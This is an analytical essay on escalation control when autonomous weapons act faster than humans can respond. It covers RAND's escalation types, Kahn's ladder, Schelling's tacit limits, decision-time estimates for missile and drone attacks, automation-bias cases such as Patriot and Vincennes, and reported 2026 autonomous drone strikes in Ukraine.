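# Escalation control when weapons act faster than people can react

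## What escalation control is and why it needs time

Escalation control is the attempt to keep a conflict within limits by restraining one's own forces and influencing the opponent's choices. Most of its theory dates from the 1950s and 1960s, when American strategists worried about nuclear war with the Soviet Union, and most of it assumes that leaders have time to see a move, interpret it and choose a reply. Weapons that find and attack targets by themselves make that assumption less safe. Armed forces are already reorganising around unmanned systems. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the US Defense Department wants an Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027.

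*Dangerous Thresholds* (2008) defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one party considers significant. Crossing such a threshold changes the kind of conflict in that party's eyes. Forrest Morgan, Karl Mueller and colleagues at RAND, a non-profit research organisation, wrote the study for the US Air Force. Under their definition, fighting can get worse without escalating. Morgan's later paper on a possible war between NATO and Russia, *Dancing with the Bear* (2012), gives the example of committing one more division. This escalates nothing if both armies already expect each other to use all their forces, but it may if both have been holding back.

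Escalation thresholds exist in people's minds, and the two sides may have different ones. During NATO's 1995 air campaign against the Bosnian Serb Army, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for an air-defence target simply because the missiles suited the job, but Serb leaders saw their use as a major escalation.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is deliberate when the side carrying it out intends it. In the First World War, German leaders ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against shipping, hoping to cripple the British war economy. They knew they were crossing a line and thought the gain would outweigh the harm to Germany. They were wrong, as Britain fought on and the United States entered the war much sooner than they had expected. Morgan, Mueller and colleagues at RAND propose deterring such escalation by convincing the opponent beforehand that crossing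 the line will do it more harm than good. A threat of punishment can do this, but the opponent may doubt that the side making the threat would accept the consequences of carrying it out, especially over something that matters more to the opponent. The researchers therefore want the threat backed by visible defences, strong enough to convince the opponent that escalation would fail as well as bring punishment.

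Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side deliberately does something that it does not consider escalatory but its opponent does. In late 1950, American-led UN forces drove into North Korea after expelling the North Korean army from the South. Officials in Washington considered the possibility that China would intervene and dismissed it. Chinese leaders had tried to signal that they would, but too subtly, and they did not realise that the signal had failed. Their intervention led to two more years of war. Historians long assumed that China intervened because UN forces approached the Yalu river, on the Chinese border. Later research in Chinese records suggests that the trigger was the crossing of the 38th parallel, the old dividing line between the two Koreas, well to the south. If that is right, the UN forces had crossed China's threshold long before they neared the Yalu.

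Deterrence does little when an opponent does not know it is escalating. RAND recommends making thresholds clear by using intelligence to work out the other side's and announcing one's own. The American warning to Saddam Hussein not to use chemical weapons in the first Gulf War announced a threshold and also carried a threat. This approach is limited because governments often do not know how they will react to an act until somebody commits it, and announcing a threshold may also reveal a weakness.

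Accidental escalation comes from an error or malfunction, or from forces acting outside their leaders' intentions. On 24 August 1940, a small group of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the following night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz, the long bombing campaign against British cities. It is uncertain how much the Berlin raid contributed, and Morgan notes that some historians think Hitler would soon have ordered the bombing of London anyway. The remedy for accidental escalation is force management, which lowers the risk of accidents without removing it. It consists of reliable equipment, training, discipline, working lines of command, and rules of engagement, which are the orders on when forces may fire.

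A remedy for one kind of escalation can make another more likely. Forces kept ready to respond quickly are meant to deter deliberate escalation, but they are also more prone to accidents, as RAND observes of American and Soviet nuclear forces in the Cold War. The kinds are also hard to tell apart from outside. When one side's bombers stray by mistake, the other side usually assumes it was intentional. Even insiders can get this wrong. Military colleges have long taught the case of General John Lavelle as one of a commander exceeding his orders, because he let American aircrews in Vietnam attack missile sites that had not yet fired on them. Morgan uses it as an example of accidental escalation, but adds in a footnote that a review ending in 2010 found Lavelle's conduct consistent with secret orders from President Nixon, which makes the escalation deliberate by the definitions above.

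All three remedies take time. Deterrence works only if someone on the other side weighs costs against gains before acting. A clear threshold helps if the opponent knows about it and can still turn back. After an accident, Morgan advises promptly assessing the likely effects and, where it would help, telling the adversary that nobody authorised the act and that it will not happen again. This advice depends on the adversary not having already responded.

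### Control and management

Morgan, Mueller and colleagues are wary of the word "control". They argue that no single party can control escalation in the ordinary sense, because any party to a conflict can escalate it. Leaders can still manage the risk by anticipating which acts might cross a threshold, recognising the danger as it develops, and influencing the unspoken bargaining between enemies who both want to keep a war limited. "Escalation control" remains the common name for this effort, but it is best read as managing risk.

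A second reason for modesty is that escalating is easier than de-escalating. Once one side has used a new weapon or bombed a new class of target, it can seldom undo the change while the war lasts. Mounting losses make victory seem more necessary and desperate measures more acceptable. Escalation can also happen by accident, whereas accidental de-escalation is, as RAND puts it, "essentially unheard of". Morgan, Mueller and colleagues therefore prefer to compare escalation to crossing a treacherous mountainside, where people can slip down by accident, rather than to the more familiar ladder, which people can't climb by accident.

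The study grew out of a 2004 US Air Force war game that ended in escalation that surprised both the players and the people running it. It was one of several such games. Morgan recalls that analysts at first blamed overly aggressive opposing teams or the futuristic weapons in some scenarios, but the unexpected escalation kept happening with many different participants and scenarios. War games are weak evidence about real wars because nobody dies in them, but these games suggest that professionals can lose control of a conflict they set out to keep limited.

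The ambition to control escalation came with nuclear weapons. The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz had argued in the early nineteenth century that war tends in theory towards the utmost exertion of both sides, but a body of theory about how to restrain it emerged only in the Cold War. In January 1954 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, announced a policy of deterring Soviet attack with "massive retaliatory power", partly because matching the Soviet conventional armies was too expensive. William Kaufmann, Bernard Brodie, Henry Kissinger, Robert Osgood and others asked who would believe such a threat over a minor provocation, and whether a war between nuclear powers could stay limited at all. That debate led to Herman Kahn's ladder of escalation and Thomas Schelling's account of limited war as bargaining, which includes brinkmanship, or coercion by raising a shared risk of disaster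 that neither side fully controls. Barry Posen's work on inadvertent escalation followed in the 1980s. The superpowers rarely tested these ideas directly. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 so frightened both governments that, on Morgan's account, they managed escalation for the rest of the Cold War mainly by keeping their own forces from fighting each other.

Crisis stability, another concept from this literature, is a situation in which neither side gains enough from striking first to be tempted to do so in a crisis. It depends largely on second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and still retaliate. A state without it may face "use-or-lose" pressure, the fear that its weapons will be destroyed on the ground if it does not fire them soon. Posen worried that even a conventional war could produce this fear. NATO attacks on Soviet air-defence radars and missile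 submarines, though sensible as conventional operations, might have led Soviet leaders to think that a disarming nuclear strike would soon be possible. Leaders who think this have a strong reason to act before they find out what the other side intended.

### Autonomous weapons and the loop

RAND treats it as "almost axiomatic" that people escalate and weapons do not, but warns that forces with more speed, range and lethality will cross thresholds faster. Autonomous weapons make the axiom somewhat harder to apply because, once activated, they select and engage targets without further human action. People still build them, set their limits and switch them on, but nobody has to choose the particular target or the moment of firing.

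There is no internationally agreed definition. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, points out that the American categories depend on what the human operator does and hardly at all on how sophisticated the machine is. A very advanced drone whose pilot picks every target is not autonomous in this sense, and a much cruder device could be. The loop in the usual phrases is the cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target:

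- With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement.
- With a human on the loop, the weapon proceeds unless a person vetoes the engagement.
- With the human out of the loop, a person can do neither.

The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system explicitly includes weapons that an operator can override, so a supervised weapon still counts as autonomous. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the definition in full. American policy did not require more than supervision. Before the 2023 revision, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, noted that the policy neither required a human in the loop nor used the phrase.

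Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with a single small drone still takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors and a commander who decides whether to attack. They expect software to take over much of this work, and they argue that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover the software that assigns targets to hundreds of drones, as well as the drones. This matters for escalation because such software could set the pace for a whole force, while a single autonomous munition affects one engagement. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days.

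### Three clocks

Debates about speed and control often conflate three processes that take very different amounts of time. The engagement, from detecting a target to firing at it, takes milliseconds to minutes. Military command takes minutes to hours because a commander has to learn what happened, decide whether to continue, and get new orders to the forces. Political decisions take hours to days because leaders have to establish what the opponent did and why, consult one another and perhaps their allies, and choose among reprisal, protest and negotiation. These are rough orders of magnitude, and the boundaries vary from case to case.

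A military incident can happen much faster than governments can resolve it. When an American reconnaissance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea in April 2001, the collision was over almost at once, but the two governments needed 11 days to arrange the return of the American crew and about three months for the aircraft. Morgan, then teaching at a US Air Force school, remembers students asking why China would do such a thing, and replying that perhaps nobody in Beijing had decided anything. Leaders on both sides had time to consider that possibility too.

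Time gives leaders a chance to catch a mistake, but they may not take it. On 4 August 1964, two days after a real attack on the USS *Maddox*, that destroyer and the USS *Turner Joy* spent hours in the Gulf of Tonkin defending themselves against North Vietnamese boats that were not there. Even during the engagement, people had time to question what they were seeing. The United States still bombed North Vietnamese naval facilities in response, and within days Congress had authorised the use of force to defend South Vietnam.

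Mixing up the clocks leads people to overrate two safeguards, the human in the loop and leaders' authority over the decision to go to war. The human in the loop works on the engagement clock, and an operator can approve every shot without any commander or minister having judged where the exchange as a whole is heading. MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* points out that few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorisation, and leaders will probably still make that decision. Fast weapons still matter, because leaders will be deciding about a situation that the weapons have already created, perhaps with ships sunk and thresholds crossed.

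Escalation is hard to control in an exchange at machine speed, where actions and reactions follow each other too fast for a human to intervene between them. If automated systems on both sides are responding to each other, the fighting could go through several rounds before a commander receives a first report, a possibility often called "flash war". To restrain their own forces, military commanders and political leaders would have to get an order through before the next shot or rely on limits built in beforehand. They can influence the opponent's choices only if someone on the other side is making them, and during the exchange the opposing leaders may know no more about it than they do. Afterwards, each government would have to work out whether it had seen a deliberate attack, a misunderstanding or a malfunction, possibly while its own automated forces were still switched on.

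## How much time a fast engagement leaves for a human

Decision time is the time left for human judgement after detection, communication and the response itself have taken their share. For an incoming weapon it is a simple sum:

$$t_{\text{decide}} = \frac{d}{v} - t_{\text{classify}} - t_{\text{communicate}} - t_{\text{fire}}$$

If a defender detects a weapon at distance *d* and it closes at speed *v*, it arrives after a time of *d/v*. The defender has to use that time to identify the object, tell whoever has authority to shoot, and allow for the shot to work. If these steps take all of that time or more, nobody can make a decision about that weapon, however good the crew is.

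### A missile coming over the horizon

A ship's radar cannot detect a low-flying missile until it rises above the horizon. Radar waves bend slightly in the atmosphere, and engineers usually allow for this by calculating the distance to the horizon as 4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂) kilometres, where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. With the radar at 20 m and the missile at 5 m, the distance is about 28 km. A missile flying at 300 m/s, a little under the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 92 seconds, and one flying at 900 m/s covers it in about 31 seconds.

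Tracking, reporting and intercepting the missile take up much of the available time. Suppose that the crew and its computers need 10 seconds to establish a track and classify it, 5 seconds to report it and 5 seconds to launch an interceptor. Suppose also that the interceptor averages 900 m/s and must meet the missile at least 5 km from the ship. These allowances are only illustrative, but they leave about 50 seconds for a decision about the slower missile and none for the faster one. Halving the tracking, reporting and launch times would give the crew about 10 seconds to decide about the faster missile, with no time for a second shot if the first one missed.

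Detecting the missile earlier gains much more time than hurrying the crew. Doubling the height of the radar to 40 m extends the horizon to only 35 km, because the distance grows with the square root of the height. A radar aircraft at 3,000 m could in principle detect the same missile from about 235 km away, which gives 13 minutes at 300 m/s and more than four at 900 m/s. Crews in a fleet with such an aircraft overhead may have time to discuss what they are seeing, while the crew of a ship on its own may not.

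Automation can also give people more time to decide by shortening the other steps. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, use US Air Force colonel John Boyd's division of command into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. They expect machines to speed up every step except deciding, which they think will still need human judgement, and they expect the human decision to benefit. But they also describe a worry about "hyperwar", in which both sides respond almost instantly and human decisions nearly disappear. Both outcomes are consistent with the time budget, because faster classification on one's own side adds to decision time and a faster attack reduces it. A commander can also use any time saved to shoot sooner instead of taking longer to decide.

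### How long people need

People can react to a simple signal in about a quarter of a second. A driver surprised by an obstacle typically takes around one and a half seconds to brake. In both cases people already know what response to make, so these times are a poor guide to how long it takes to judge whether a blip on a screen is an airliner.

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons, argues that sound judgement takes at least one minute. In Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*, he writes that people who think for less time overlook contradictory information, suppress doubt and invent causes and intentions. People do have these tendencies, but one minute is too simple a cutoff. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced fireground commanders in the 1980s and found that they made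 most of their decisions in under a minute, usually by recognising a familiar kind of situation. Klein and Daniel Kahneman later agreed that such intuition is trustworthy when the environment has regular patterns and people have had long practice with prompt feedback. Air-defence crews practise often in simulators but have very little experience of real attacks, and an enemy has good reason to break the patterns they know.

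The ship in the example has slightly less than a minute against the slower missile. That is enough time for a trained crew to recognise a standard attack, but probably not enough to notice something odd about an attack and ask another ship about it.

### Decision time across weapons

The figures below are rough, and some depend heavily on where the defender's sensors are. The drone row assumes that 50 small drones arrive together at 20 to 40 m/s and that the defender first detects them 2 km away.

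| Attack | Time from warning to effect | Time left for human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | About 30 minutes | Perhaps 5 to 10 minutes for a national leader |
| Submarine-launched ballistic missile | About 10 to 15 minutes, less from close to the coast | A few minutes at most |
| Sea-skimming anti-ship missile | 30 to 90 seconds | None to about 50 seconds |
| Swarm of small drones | 50 to 100 seconds | 1 to 2 seconds per drone, before any subtractions |
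| High-energy laser | None, as light covers 10 km in 33 microseconds | None before the beam arrives, then perhaps seconds while it burns through |
| Cyberattack | Milliseconds to minutes once triggered | Often none, although preparation may take months |
| Jamming and other electronic attack | None | None before it takes effect |

An intercontinental missile is many times faster than an anti-ship missile, but it leaves far more time to react because it has to cross thousands of kilometres and satellites can detect the heat of its engines soon after launch. A government still has only minutes to decide about nuclear war, and the pressure is greatest if it plans to launch on warning, before the first warheads land. But a president has time to ask a question and hear the answer, while an officer facing a supersonic missile at the horizon does not.

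Drones are slow, so a crew would have plenty of time to deal with one. If fifty arrive at once, a person who has to approve every shot has only a second or two to consider each one. Adding operators helps only if they can divide up the targets without confusing one another.

The best measurement of how fast a cyberattack can spread comes from the Slammer worm, which hit the civilian internet in January 2003. The number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and David Moore and colleagues, who reconstructed the worm's spread, found that it reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. No human response could have stopped it in that time. An intruder who wants to damage a particular power station works much more slowly and may spend months inside the network, which gives defenders a chance to find the intrusion before it does damage.

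All these times are for defence. A government hit by a laser or a cyberattack has no time to prevent the damage, but it can usually take days to decide whether to retaliate. It loses that time only if it has set up the system that detects an attack to retaliate automatically.

### Automatic defences and their supervisors

For decades, navies and armies have handled very short decision times by letting machines fire under supervision. Phalanx, the American gun that protects ships at close range, has its own radar and a rapid-fire 20 mm cannon. In automatic mode it searches for objects, checks their speed and course against preset criteria, tracks those that qualify and opens fire. It then follows both the target and its own bullets to correct its aim. The gun is effective to about 1.5 km, a distance that a missile covers in five seconds at 300 m/s and in less than two at 900 m/s. An operator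 can watch the tracks and order the gun to hold fire, but in practice the important choice is whether to switch on automatic mode.

The short range limits the area a mistake can affect, but it doesn't prevent mistakes. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate USS *Jarrett* had its Phalanx gun in automatic mode when the battleship USS *Missouri* released chaff, strips of reflective material meant to confuse missiles. The gun fired at the chaff, and some rounds hit the *Missouri*.

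Aegis, which controls the weapons of American cruisers and destroyers, works at much longer range and gives its crew more choices. The crew works below deck and sees each track as a symbol on a screen, with its number, height, speed, course and any reply to the ship's identification signal. Paul Scharre, who worked on the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy, describes in *Army of None* (2018) how a captain sets rules in advance for how Aegis should treat tracks with particular features. Some settings require a person to authorise each launch. In the most automatic setting, called Auto-Special, Aegis fires at any track that meets the rules unless somebody intervenes, which the crew can do with a fire-inhibit switch.

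Patriot, the US Army's long-range air-defence missile system, has a similar choice of modes. Its operators watch tracks that the computer has already labelled as aircraft, ballistic missiles or anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. In semi-automatic mode a person has to order the launch, while in automatic mode the system launches unless a person stops it.

The difference between requiring a human to approve a shot and only letting them veto it matters most when they don't react in time. A weapon that needs approval does not fire, and the missile hits, while a weapon that can only be vetoed fires. A navy that expects supersonic missiles therefore has a strong reason to choose the veto, but two seconds of hesitation may then let the weapon shoot down somebody else's aircraft.

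Sharkey does not count Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome or Germany's Mantis gun as fully autonomous, because they defend a fixed spot, do not target people, and start work only when humans switch them on in an emergency. The Pentagon's definition includes weapons under supervision, which suggests that they are. For escalation, their defensive purpose matters more than the label. A gun that can only hit things coming at its own ship is unlikely to open a new front, although it can still shoot down an aircraft.

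### What people did with the time they had

In 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when the computer reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Petrov waited, then told his superiors it was a false alarm, although he was not certain. Sunlight reflected off clouds had registered on the satellites as rocket engines. Petrov later explained that an American first strike with only five missiles made no sense, and that ground radars had not confirmed a launch.

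Sharkey, in Scientific American, concludes that an autonomous system given the same inputs as Petrov would have decided to fire. That depends on its programming. A rule requiring confirmation from ground radar would have kept it waiting too, and Petrov had no authority to launch anything. He did have a few minutes, and he knew how a nuclear war would probably begin and how new the satellite system was, neither of which was on the screen. A programmer could have written down some of that knowledge, but only by anticipating this failure.

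The crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* also had minutes to decide, and they made the wrong decision even though the ship's computer system had correct information. On 3 July 1988, during a gun battle with Iranian boats, they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. They knew that two Iraqi missiles had hit the frigate USS *Stark* in the same waters a year earlier while its Phalanx was on standby, killing 37 sailors.

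Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation for the US Navy found that the captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire. Crew members reported that it was descending towards them, but the Aegis recordings showed an airliner climbing steadily. They also took it for an F-14 fighter, partly because of a military identification signal that probably came from another aircraft at the airport. Under stress, they had interpreted the information to fit the attack they expected.

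In this case, a human decision destroyed an airliner that correct data on the ship's own computers might have saved. Defenders of automation can fairly cite it, since a firing rule that required a descending track would have spared the aircraft. The case is also evidence that a few more minutes do not always produce better judgement, because the crew became more confident in a mistake during the time they had.

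On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both of its crew. The battery's computer had mistaken the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, and the Patriot crew accepted the classification. The Tornado's identification equipment, which had probably failed, sent no reply. According to the British accident inquiry, the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

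A day later an American F-16 pilot, whose instruments warned that a radar had locked on to the aircraft, fired a missile that hit the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In Scharre's reconstruction, the computers showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready as a precaution. The system was in automatic mode, so on this account it fired once the launchers were ready, without anyone deciding to shoot.

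Patriot also successfully engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in that war. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, criticised a largely automatic operating procedure and crews who had learned to trust the software. The board wanted operators to have more control.

### Why a veto may exist only on paper

The Patriot crews' behaviour fits what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested for it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). They gave 80 students a simulated flying task that involved keeping a target in view and watching gauges for certain events. Some students had a computer aid that announced the events and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the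 gauges were always right.

The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students without an aid responded correctly to 97 percent of these, and students with the aid to only 59 percent. On six other occasions the aid gave wrong advice that the gauges plainly contradicted, and the students with the aid followed it about 65 percent of the time on average.

Students in a laboratory are poor stand-ins for an air-defence crew, since they face no consequences for being wrong. But Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also tested professional airline pilots in a 1998 simulator study, and despite their experience the pilots missed about 55 percent of the failures that the automation did not report. In a 2000 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer such errors if they expected to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Commanders could hold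 crews to account in the same ways, although accountability for accuracy probably also makes people slower.

A crew may still do better with the aid than without it. The experiments looked at cases where the aid failed, but a good aid is right most of the time. Without one, a crew would often not see a sea-skimming missile until too late. But people who use an aid reliable enough to be worth having also learn that checking it seldom turns up an error.

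A veto can therefore fail in several ways while remaining in the rules. The operator may not have enough time to react, or may see only the machine's conclusion and have nothing independent to compare it with, as when a screen shows an aircraft 30 km away as an anti-radiation missile. The operator also has more to fear from wrongly stopping the system, which may get everyone on the ship killed within a minute, than from wrongly letting it fire, which will lead to an inquiry. Even if the operator does decide to stop the system, an enemy may have jammed the radio link that carries the order to the weapon.

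Even people who must approve every strike can have too little time to judge if targets come quickly enough. Moffett (2026) reports in *Faster, not wiser* that the US military's Maven system has helped to generate more than 1,000 targets a day. At 1,000 a day, one team working around the clock would have 86 seconds for each target, and ten teams sharing the work would have about 14 minutes. Either is a long time for a ship under attack, but verifying a building may take hours. On 28 February 2026, in the opening hours of the American and Israeli operation against Iran, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed more than 156 people, most of them children. A US inquiry found that the school was still on file as part of a neighbouring military compound, although the two had been separate for years. Officials blamed the old data and said the technology was not at fault. A reviewer who sees only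 the file cannot catch such a mistake in 86 seconds or in 14 minutes.

The human decision that matters often comes well before a fast weapon engages, when someone chooses its criteria, area and mode. That person has time to think but does not yet know what the weapon will encounter. American policy places some limits on this delegation.

### Autonomous weapons in use now

People still choose the targets for most armed drones. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes how Ukrainian forces killed a five-man Russian squad north of Dobropillya with three aerial drones and two ground vehicles, each ground vehicle carrying a heavy machine gun. Operators controlled all five machines. The CSIS researchers found that an ordinary strike with a single small drone still takes several people.

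Terminal guidance and target selection are easy to confuse in reports about more autonomous drones. Terminal guidance steers the drone over the last part of the flight, after a person has picked out a vehicle or building, and keeps it on course if the radio link fails. In target selection, the software picks the vehicle or building. Both need a camera and a small computer on board, and they may look identical from the ground. Only target selection makes the drone an autonomous weapon system in the sense used here.

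Weapons were selecting their own targets before the war in Ukraine. Israel's Harpy and Harop circle over an area, detect radar signals, classify them as friendly or enemy, and dive on the enemy radars. This target category is narrow, and radars reveal their location by transmitting. A case from Libya is more contested. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* covered a UN panel's report that autonomous aircraft may have attacked forces loyal to the general Khalifa Haftar. Investigators found the remains of a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone, but it was unclear who had deployed it, and wreckage alone can't show which mode a drone was in.

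The claim that fully autonomous drones have killed soldiers in Ukraine goes back to a single report, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), published on 10 June. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, who described a test from about two years earlier. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), by the Cambridge researcher Gerald Mako, ten drones flew to an area near Chasiv Yar, cut their communications and switched to what the developers called "Terminator mode". They then searched for targets and attacked without anyone approving the choice. Kokhanovskyy said of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" (quoted in Castellanos-Jankiewicz, *AI Is Killing Autonomously*, 2026).

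If this account is accurate, it is a clear case of autonomous drones selecting people as targets. But the evidence is thin. It comes from a man who sells drones, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. Nobody watched the deaths through the drones' cameras. According to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), piloted drones inspected the area afterwards and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the testers inferred that the autonomous drones had killed them. It is also unclear how well the autonomous drones chose targets compared with human pilots, and the test apparently took place only once.

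The evidence for a Russian strike on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is better. *The New York Times* reported it on 24 August, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the findings behind its report. Ukrainian investigators examined several Russian Molniya drones, cheap aircraft that look like large model planes. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and a group of about six flew without transmitting any radio signals. They contained Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. The computer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, and it held terrain images for navigation and code for the kinds of object the drone was supposed to recognise and attack.

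The evidence suggests that the operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and left the software to choose a target there, probably a propane tank. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that the experts believe these were the first deaths Russia inflicted without a human in the loop.

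That description is probably right, but it could mislead. The software had not chosen these three people. The drone seems to have killed them because its navigation failed on the way to a tank. People had also chosen the place, so the machine had much less freedom than in the test near Chasiv Yar. The account relies largely on Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in publicising Russian misconduct, and Meduza notes that the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three. Nvidia did confirm that the photographs of other wreckage showed its product. That alone is weak evidence, because the same computer could run terminal guidance. The missing antennas and the code with its list of target types are stronger evidence.

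The machine vision that both armies use on a large scale still only follows targets that an operator has picked, but both are now experimenting with target selection. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has said that Ukraine is testing its own in Crimea. This seems inconsistent with Ukraine's official position, as Small Wars Journal describes it, that it does not field systems able to select and attack targets without human involvement, though testing a system is not the same as fielding it. In *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026), soldiers told Radio Europa Liberă that people still decide whether to attack. However, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's warning that AI may be taking the lead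 in battlefield decisions by 2027.

Neither Ukrainian case is evidence of a flash war, because neither involved automated systems on both sides reacting to each other. The drones flew slowly enough for people to follow, so the more likely reason for leaving people out is jamming, which has made it hard to keep a radio link to a drone near its target. Once the link is lost, the drone may have ten minutes left to fly, but a commander who learns in that time of a ceasefire, or of civilians at the petrol station, cannot call it back.

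## Thresholds, pauses and signals

Classical escalation theory is largely about the choices leaders make during a conflict, which it describes as a sequence of moves. After each move, leaders can decide whether to go further, respond in kind or stop. A commander who cannot call back a drone has lost one such choice.

### Kahn's ladder

The best-known escalation ladder comes from *On Escalation* (1965) by Herman Kahn, a physicist who had left RAND to co-found the Hudson Institute. Each of its 44 rungs is a kind of act, from a dispute that the two sides only half seriously treat as a crisis to a war in which they fire without any plan. Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder* reproduces the list with Kahn's remarks. Kahn sorted the rungs into seven groups and put a threshold between each group and the next, where he expected the character of the conflict to change sharply. He used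 "central" war to mean war on the American and Soviet homelands.

| Group | Rungs | Examples | Threshold above the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcrisis manoeuvring | 1–3 | Diplomatic gestures, solemn declarations | Don't rock the boat |
| Traditional crises | 4–9 | Show of force, mobilisation | Nuclear war is unthinkable |
| Intense crises | 10–20 | Large conventional war, worldwide blockade | No nuclear use |
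| Bizarre crises | 21–25 | Local nuclear war | Central sanctuary |
| Exemplary central attacks | 26–31 | Attacks on a dam or an evacuated city | Central war |
| Military central wars | 32–38 | Slow hunting down of missiles and submarines | City targeting |
| Civilian central wars | 39–44 | Trading cities, "spasm" war | None |

Kahn explained movement between the rungs as a competition in taking risks. In quotations collected by the Hudson Institute, he writes that either side in a limited conflict could usually win by putting in more effort, provided the other did not match it. Both sides hold back mainly because they fear the opponent will react or overreact, and much less because of the drawbacks of the step itself. That fear weakens when not escalating looks worse. Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022) lists two such situations, when a state thinks its existence is at stake and when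 it is losing at the current level of fighting.

Kahn called his escalation ladder a "scenario generator" and wrote that many paths led from a minor crisis to all-out war, none of them inevitable. He also compared escalation to a lift, which can pass a floor without stopping, in a department store with seven floors and several options on each. He admitted that the ladder's upper rungs assumed rational leaders and dealt badly with ambiguity. According to a CSIS analysis, many strategists dismiss the 44 rungs as falsely precise, but the picture of orderly, almost predictable steps still underlies much thinking about deterrence. That is a fair criticism of how people have read Kahn, but less so of his own account.

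Kahn had become more hopeful that escalation could be controlled. According to Prospect, he had earlier written as if it probably could not be, but the peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis suggested otherwise. He noticed the same change in his audiences, who had learned to pause before replying to an attack. When he asked what the president would do if a Soviet strike destroyed New York, the great majority in 1965 said that he should get on the hot line, the direct link between Washington and Moscow. Kahn thought that five years earlier most would have chosen a huge retaliation without contacting the Soviets or even investigating.

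Rung 15 of Kahn's ladder, "barely nuclear war", depends on a pause more than any other rung. It covers a nuclear weapon that goes off by accident or without authority. Kahn put it below the threshold of nuclear use because the other side would presumably accept it as an accident or a limited episode. But the rung also covers a state that fires a weapon deliberately and pretends it was a mistake, and the victim would need time to tell the difference.

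### Limits that both sides can see

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the Harvard economist Thomas Schelling (1980) asked how enemies who cannot negotiate might still agree on limits. He called this tacit bargaining and tested it with small puzzles. In one, two commanders who cannot communicate must each order troops to a line on a map. If the lines overlap or leave a gap, the troops fight, which neither commander wants. Most people who tried it drew their line along the river on the map. The 15 who did not drew 14 different lines, and only one of the 56 possible pairings between them would have avoided a clash.

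The sample was small and informal, but the result illustrates Schelling's main point. A limit holds because it is conspicuous and each side expects the other to notice it, whether or not it is fair. The armies that fought in Europe in the Second World War did not use gas against each other, and Schelling thinks that "no gas" was almost the only rule they could have reached without talking. "Some gas" would have raised questions of how much, where and against whom. In Korea the United States did not bomb across the Yalu and used no nuclear weapons, while its enemies did not attack American bases in Japan. Schelling concludes that limited war takes place in "a lumpy, discrete world", where people recognise differences in kind far better than differences in degree.

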